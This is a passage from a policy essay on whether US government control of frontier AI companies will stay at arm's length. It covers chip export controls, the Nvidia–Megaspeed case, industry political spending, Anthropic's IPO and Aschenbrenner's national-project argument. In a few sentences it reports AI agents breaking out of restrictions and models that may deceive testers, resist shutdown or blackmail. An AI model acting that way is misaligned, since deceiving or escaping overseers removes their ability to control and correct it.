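10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

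On 100,000 chips, that is about 29 days. At the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's eight-chip servers, the cluster would need about 128 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use.

Tamarack would find it hard to do this secretly. It would have to order 12,500 servers, find a very large building and arrange a power supply, and each step would leave records at other companies. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $139 million. Tamarack could use 10,000 chips and only 13 megawatts, but the run would then take more than nine months, and its competitors would probably have better models by then.

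The threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. The table shows the effect if the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 100,000 | 128 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 33,000 | 43 MW |
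| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 26 hours | 3,700 | 5 MW |

After one year, another company could match Tamarack's model without reaching the threshold, and after three years it could do so with a cluster that few people would notice. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but then it would cover more and more small companies with harmless models.

A fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading developers, because they tend to use better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to build the same model with less compute. It would therefore probably cover the first company to reach AGI but miss many of the companies that copied it a few years later.

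### Export licenses

A company that wants to sell advanced chips to a restricted country has to apply to the Commerce Department for a license. Officials learn who the buyer is and how many chips it wants, and they can refuse. The department introduced the controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, an announcement from its export-control bureau, BIS.

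American policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in exchange for 15% of the sales, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (The Japan News, 2025).

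In December 2025 the administration also agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A January rule then required a third-party review and tied sales to China to sales in the United States, and Trump wanted a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, Lau and colleagues report. If Tencent's chips were as fast as Tamarack's, they could finish the 10^26 run in 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

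A government that takes a share of each sale has a financial reason to approve it. The licensing system is still in force in December 2026, but its strictness depends heavily on who runs it.

### Checks on cloud customers

A company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

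A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 tries to stop this. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives companies based in certain countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule lists 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). It also applies when the data center trains a model for such a company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Data centers that already provide that much computing power have 90 days to get a license.

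The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like Tamarack's scores about 16,000 when working with 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about 750 chips, which would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule had let a buyer import more than twice as much each year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The new limit is low enough to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 750 chips could match a model that originally took 10^26 operations in less than five months.

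The department relies on companies to enforce this by checking each other. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centers whether their customers have owners in the listed countries. If a data center won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials may learn who is renting large amounts of computing power abroad, although a determined customer could hide behind a shell company.

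The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also asked Congress for authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed a bill granting that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, but it hasn't become law. The department now says some rentals were illegal even under earlier rules, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power.

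These checks do not cover data centers inside the United States. Biden's 2023 order also called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but even that would not have covered an American developer renting chips from an American company.

### Tracking where the chips go

An export license specifies where a chip should go, but smugglers can move it afterwards. Location verification would let officials check where the chip is. One proposed method times a signal's round trip between the chip and a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip is within about 300 kilometers of that computer.

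Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. The software can't switch them off, and customers could originally choose whether to use it (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Tamarack's one cluster contains, and Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing to use it (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

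According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine only if it belongs to one of Nvidia's two latest generations. The H200 is older than both, so verification is weaker for the best chip that Chinese companies may legally buy. In early December 2026, Nvidia required the software as a supplier's policy, but Congress was close to making it a legal requirement because of a scandal at Nvidia.

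### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to a government statement reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June 2025 American agents visited the company with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. But the department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before selling controlled technology to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. For the 17 months in between, Nvidia's own policy toward Megaspeed was stricter than the government's. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

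The government acted after the case became a scandal. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump pressed it to. China denies the spying allegation, Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe she was a spy, and the attorney general says investigators have reached no conclusion.

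On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed, though it was still investigating. The day before, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, complained that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

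A chip industry with only a few designers is easier to regulate, but each designer has a lot of political influence. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months on the Megaspeed case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The administration was also divided over export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Treasury, State and Defense had agreed on stricter rules but Commerce had held them up, according to finanzen.at's *USA setzen Firma Megaspeed in Nvidia-Kontroverse auf schwarze Liste* (2026).

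### The year-end defense bill

The scandal helped supporters of three export-control bills get them into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

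The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The bill also covers remote access, which could help settle the doubts about the November rule. The original version instead gave Congress 30 days to block certain licenses by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

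The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act targets companies that make chipmaking equipment. Under it, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on foreign companies directly.

A former congressman argues against all three in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same will happen with chips. He notes that China's Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

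The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's sales are weaker evidence. Demand for AI chips is growing quickly, so Huawei might have sold many more even without the controls. The number of chips sold also doesn't measure how powerful they are. Controls can slow China down now while encouraging it to build an industry that Washington can't influence later, so their value depends partly on how soon AGI arrives.

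### Training reports and power permits at home

An American developer doesn't need an export license to buy chips for a data center in Texas, so officials don't learn of the purchase through export licensing. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, in addition to giving notice of frontier training runs. Trump revoked the order in 2025, and no general federal reporting rule seems to have replaced it.

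Congress could bring these reports back and ask both developers and cloud companies for them. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it would know that a customer had bought 69 million chip-hours. It might also be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading the customer's data, because a cluster serving customers has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly uses data stored on site. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government register of this information would be a very attractive target for spies.

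Of these instruments, only power and building permits routinely apply to American developers. A company that wants a 128-megawatt data center needs land, building permits and a grid connection, so officials learn the project's location and size long before any training starts, and they can delay or refuse it. But local authorities, state regulators and utilities usually make these decisions, and they consider factors such as noise, water, air pollution and the load on the grid. A permit doesn't normally specify which models the owner may train. Cutting off electricity to a running data center would stop a dangerous training run, but also everyone else's work in the building.

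### How far chip controls can replace control of companies

One of governments' main aims for frontier AI is to keep it from rivals. Chip controls can do much of this without affecting who owns or runs an American developer, so in this respect they support the forecast. They even favor American companies. The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

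Chip controls do much less for the other aims. They don't stop anyone from stealing model weights, and a thief could run one copy of a stolen model on perhaps a few dozen chips. They don't give the armed forces access to a model either. They could prevent a catastrophe only if it required a large new training run and officials knew which run to stop.

Officials would have difficulty knowing which run to stop. An inspector with perfect information about Tamarack's hardware would know that 100,000 chips had been busy for 29 days, but not whether the result was an ordinary chatbot or an AGI, whether it had deceived its testers, or whether it was already designing its successor. If it was designing its successor, better algorithms might arrive much faster than the table assumes. Officials worried about this would still need testers or inspectors inside the company.

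Using chip controls against American developers could also end arm's-length regulation. If officials decided which developer got the next 100,000 chips, they would be deciding which company could train its next model, whereas a cap on the size of everyone's training runs would be a general rule. Sastry and colleagues discuss steering computing power toward beneficial projects or a joint "AI megaproject", and warn that compute governance could concentrate power.

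The government already has some of this control over Nvidia. It has negotiated a share of some of Nvidia's sales and can decide which foreign customers the company may supply, and the president helped choose its chief executive. This isn't direct evidence against a forecast about AI developers, since Nvidia is mainly their supplier. But Google designs its own AI chips, and if other developers do the same, the government could gain similar control over them by regulating their chips.

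## The money and political power behind private development

AI developers and their investors can also put pressure on governments by financing election campaigns, hiring lobbyists, sending former colleagues into government and warning that acting against them would hurt the whole economy. This pressure could keep the companies in private hands even if many officials wanted to take them over. But the industry has lost several fights over regulation, and stopping a takeover may require a quite different kind of power from stopping a law.

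### How the industry gets its influence

AI companies spend much less on lobbying than their investors and executives give in elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. Meta reported about $24 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave $116 million in the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million. Most of the money from both pairs went to Republicans.

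Some officials who deal with AI used to invest in or run technology companies. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, is a venture capitalist. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. People with this background probably don't want the state to run AI companies, but they don't reliably support every developer. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

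The economy's dependence on AI may protect AI companies more than their political allies do. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary software and American companies import many of the machines. Still, a president who disrupted the industry would risk a recession.

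That risk can also be a reason to intervene. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and President Trump then pressed the board to take him back. It is unclear how much the share price influenced Trump, but if a company is important enough to the economy, a president may start to care who manages it.

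### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's listing that same month raised more money than any previous listing. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar promises of shares. Including those promised shares, its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading and ended the day at about $1.8 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

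Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at its October sales rate of $81 billion a year. The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon is also a large shareholder, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a major customer and much of its investment.

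Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks in a prospectus. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic spent 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages on them and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that a serious incident at any developer, even a competitor, could lead to sweeping regulation.

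Anthropic's political warnings are more specific. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, but that it told investors officials' opinion of it could affect its commercial customers and restrictions like those of June could return. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the company might also face investigations because of its views on AI safety, or worse treatment than its competitors when it bids for contracts or applies for staff visas. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

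These warnings could help the government in court. When a company claims that a regulation amounts to a taking of its property, one factor judges consider is whether the rule upset investors' reasonable expectations. Someone who bought Anthropic shares after reading the prospectus would struggle to claim surprise. Fortune (2026) reported that David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, argued after the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. The warnings would help much less if the government seized the company outright, because it would owe compensation anyway.

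### How public shareholders affect a takeover or a pause

Anthropic's stock market listing makes a cheap government takeover harder to defend. In 1918 the government paid the railroads according to their average income over three years. A formula based on past income would give Anthropic's owners very little, because the company had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Before the listing, officials could have dismissed a private valuation as a guess by a few optimistic investors, but a court would find it difficult to ignore a share price that the stock exchange publishes every day.

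A takeover would also hurt more voters, though perhaps fewer than the size of the listing suggests. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 13 billion shares. The public offering was therefore only about 7.5% of the company. Many more people own a little of Anthropic indirectly, through shares in Amazon or Google or through a pension fund that holds them. A fund manager can complain to Congress on behalf of thousands of savers, even if they have no view on who should own an AI company.

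The effect on a pause is less obvious. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the share sales brought in about $105 billion more before fees. It could therefore pay these bills through a 90-day wait many times over even if it earned nothing, and its existing models would keep earning money.

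Competition is a bigger obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on launching new models, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that analysts might call Anthropic too cautious if OpenAI released a better model while Anthropic waited. The founders control most of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't replace the managers, but they could sell their shares. A falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money for more chips.

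So the listing mainly discourages Anthropic from pausing alone. A law that made every developer wait would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, and a company with so much cash could probably withstand the delay. That may be one reason its chief executive could publicly ask for limits on the whole industry when the company was about to sell shares.

### The fight over state laws

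The industry has put much of its political effort into preemption, which means replacing state AI laws with a federal rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal money for broadband, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

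The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. The result was still a bad defeat for an industry with a sympathetic White House and Republican majorities in both chambers. Many Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their state powers, and the ban would also have affected state laws on popular causes such as protecting children online.

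Preemption failed again that autumn, when its supporters tried to put it into the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept adding AI rules. New York's governor approved the first version of the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois added compulsory audits in July 2026.

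The industry has been better at weakening laws than at preventing them. New York's law, for example, ended up with weaker penalties and no audit requirement. In Congress, preemption of state laws has lost ground since June, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act now wants federal minimum standards that would leave stricter state laws in place.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In the 2026 midterms, two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

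| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman | Anthropic and Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided a few days after the vote | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its best result was in a New York Democratic primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Bores lost despite $15 million in support from Public First. But in South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a state where Republicans usually win easily. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's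 SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who ended up backing state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

The two networks also became cautious about being visible to voters. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Primaries are cheaper to influence because fewer people vote in them, so this may have been partly tactical. But by autumn, AI industry support could also embarrass a candidate.

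Public opinion had turned against the industry by election day. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same poll, 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

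This is poor evidence of who voters think should own AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centers were not voters' most important issue, and a poll in Wisconsin ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. When researchers asked Americans in August why they opposed local data centers, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, according to the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo. A government-owned data center would raise the same environmental concerns because it would use just as much water and electricity.

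### Blocking a takeover and blocking a law

These defeats show that the industry cannot prevent regulation. They are weaker evidence that it could not prevent a takeover, because the politics of a takeover differ in at least two ways.

The AI companies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic's money helped elect some of the strictest regulators in the country. But a government takeover would probably unite the companies against it. Both election networks want a successful private AI industry, and so do the cloud companies, chipmakers and investment funds that depend on it. They would have allies who don't care much about AI, such as Republicans who object to socialism and other business owners who fear their companies would be taken over next.

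It is also easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. A government takeover would require a bill, because a president can't lawfully seize a developer without Congress except perhaps on very narrow grounds. The industry needed a majority in both chambers to pass preemption, but to block a takeover bill it would only need to keep 41 senators on its side.

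This protection has gaps. Congress can pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority in the Senate, and Senator Bernie Sanders calls his plan to take half of the companies' stock a tax. The Senate's experts on procedure might reject that description, and the president could still veto the plan. In an emergency, senators might stop listening to donors. AT&T was one of the country's most powerful companies in 1918, yet only four House members voted against the telephone takeover.

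A developer could also come under public ownership if it ran out of money. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 to prevent a wider collapse, and their shareholders' political connections didn't stop it. If Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't pay for the computing it had promised to buy, the losses would spread to some of the largest companies on the stock market. Officials might then rescue it in exchange for shares. In October 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies, HR NEWS reports. If Congress refused to bail them out, it would rule out one of the more plausible ways they could become publicly owned, though Congress has rarely kept such a promise in a crisis.

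Political influence also did little for Anthropic against the Pentagon's designation and the June export order, which the executive branch issued without needing a vote in Congress. According to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*, the company warned investors that its political activity and its executives' statements could provoke government measures that its competitors would escape. Money may therefore protect a company's ownership better than its freedom to make decisions.

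### What the Democratic majorities change

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be much less friendly to the industry. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Engadget) suggested in October that Anthropic had timed its listing well, because it would avoid a few months of worse politics. But Democrats will still need about four Republican senators to pass most bills, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass.

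Congressional committee chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath without the president's signature. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have promised to examine the Nvidia scandal and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These investigations could give Congress much of the information that state transparency laws have so far failed to provide, and would make it harder for officials and companies to keep informal arrangements secret. Some Democratic leaders have considered a special committee on AI, but several incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' authority.

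Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many bills for the new session. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until several federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban self-improvement and superintelligence and create an independent safety agency. These proposals would restrict what companies can build, in some cases severely, but would not change who owns the companies.

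Some Republicans are also interested in regulation. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. Moderate bills on incident reporting or testing could get the four Republican votes in the Senate more easily than a ban could. The states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and take full control of six more state governments, and the president can't veto state laws.

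The election will therefore most likely lead to more regulation and scrutiny of privately owned companies, which fits the forecast well. The forecast would be at risk later if these majorities passed broad emergency powers and a frightened administration then used them to direct a company's research.

### Government shareholdings

A government stake is a halfway case because the company stays mostly private but the state gains from its success. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that Intel had expected to receive mostly as grants. The investment is passive on paper, since the government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But two weeks before the deal Trump had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation, which gave Intel's managers a good reason to keep him happy whatever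 the contract said. Trump said afterwards that he would make deals like it all day long.

Sam Altman's reported offer of 5% of each leading AI company would give the government larger stakes. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at the offer price. Suppose the commerce secretary concluded that one of Anthropic's models was dangerous, and that blocking it would lower the share price by 20%. The government's stake would lose $15 billion in value on the day it announced the order. A conscientious official would issue the order anyway, but would know that newspapers would report the loss.

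The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits through the corporate tax. That is a larger claim than 5% of the shares would give it, and few people think it makes honest regulation impossible. But the tax applies to all companies at the same rate, so if one AI developer loses a customer to another, the Treasury gains from one roughly what it loses from the other. If the government owned shares in only one of them, it would care which one won. If all the leading developers gave the government the same percentage of their shares, it would have less reason to favor one over another, but it would still have a reason to protect them from a startup, or from a safety rule that hurt them all.

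The government's record as a part-owner is mixed. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury owned about 61% of it, while a separate federal agency regulated car safety. When that agency fined Toyota $16.4 million in 2010 for reporting a defect too slowly, some people suspected it of favoring GM. Yet a federal investigation with NASA's help later found no fault in Toyota's electronics that would explain sudden acceleration, which helped Toyota. The Treasury also tried to stay out of GM's daily business and sold its last shares in 2013. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the administration used its special share to keep a plant open.

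Arm's-length regulation was possible at GM because the officials who held the shares were separate from those who regulated safety. The first group wanted to sell the shares, and the second worked under a statute that covered every carmaker. AI has no such statute yet. The commerce secretary negotiated the Intel deal and also runs the department that controls chip exports and imposed the June export restrictions on Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary the power to block models. If the same department also managed a stake in Anthropic, outsiders would have no good way to tell a safety decision from a business decision.

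## The objection that light regulation cannot survive a credible AGI

The evidence so far concerns how governments treat AI companies that have not built AGI. Many people who expect AGI soon think this is the wrong evidence. They expect the government to tolerate private development only until officials believe a company is about to build AGI, and then to take charge.

### Aschenbrenner's argument and its later versions

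The best-known version comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a single government project. He makes the case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. It is mainly a prediction, though he also considers a government project the least bad option. The argument has four premises:

1. AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Whoever controls superintelligence will have a decisive military and economic advantage, and a lead of a few months could settle a war.
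2. Officials will recognize this in time to act, even if they are late and clumsy.
3. No government will leave such power to a private company, whose chief executive might be able to use it to overthrow the state.
4. Licensing and safety standards suit technologies that change slowly. They can't keep out determined foreign spies or guide decisions when the situation changes every week.

He concludes that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through literal nationalization. He compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests that the AI companies and cloud providers would more or less voluntarily form a joint venture with the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Even if shareholders kept every share, the forecast of arm's-length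 regulation would be false, because the companies would no longer choose their own research or staff.

Later versions of the objection assume less. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the technology analyst Ben Thompson imagined a private company that had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. In a passage Gruber (2026) quotes, he says the United States would have every incentive to destroy such a company. Thompson accepted that current models were nowhere near that powerful. His version requires only a government that keeps punishing a company until it submits, not a grand project.

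Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up Thompson's point that Americans elect their government but not Anthropic's managers. The title suggests a different remedy, though, since a government can regulate weapons makers very strictly without owning them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more about how to run a government project than whether one will happen. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, AI researchers and data-center builders, and concludes that such a project would not be easy to set up and secure.

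If each of Aschenbrenner's four premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. They aren't independent, because one frightening demonstration could convince officials of several at once, but they do have quite different weaknesses.

### Whether officials would recognize AGI in time

The Cairo Review points out that AI systems which improve themselves might never produce a moment like the first atomic test, which left no doubt about what the scientists had built. Officials would have to judge from test scores, company briefings and rumors, and the companies may be slow to notice what their own systems are doing. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their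 restrictions in July.

Officials may also hear a warning without believing it. On 22 November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that coming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Nine days later, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin still described President Trump as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation.

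Officials who believed the warnings might still disagree about the remedy. The R Street Institute reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that nationalization would speed up the fusion of companies and government already under way. Trump was more sympathetic to public ownership stakes. In June he said that he and Senator Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*.

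Aschenbrenner expects officials to react late. He recalls that in early 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows as Covid spread. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, a government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. For months in 1941, the committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

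These examples show that a government can ignore a danger and then reverse itself very quickly. But a late reversal might not refute the forecast, which only has to hold until a system meets a named definition of AGI. If officials take control six months after that, private companies will already have built AGI, and Aschenbrenner could still be right that a government project follows. He accepts that officials might not understand what is happening until the middle of an "intelligence explosion", by which he means very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

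Some critics doubt that AGI will come by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's case for that date depended on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. This suggests a later takeover, but it doesn't show that officials would hold back once they were convinced AGI was coming. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* goes further and expresses doubt that the government would form Aschenbrenner's consortium even if AGI arrived on schedule.

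### Whether AGI would be decisive

In November 2026 no developer had a large lead. Zvi's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and was three points behind on another. A week later, *AI #196* reported that users were also very positive about Google's new model, Neon. If three companies reached AGI within a few weeks of each other, none would have a monopoly, and the government could buy from whichever one accepted its terms.

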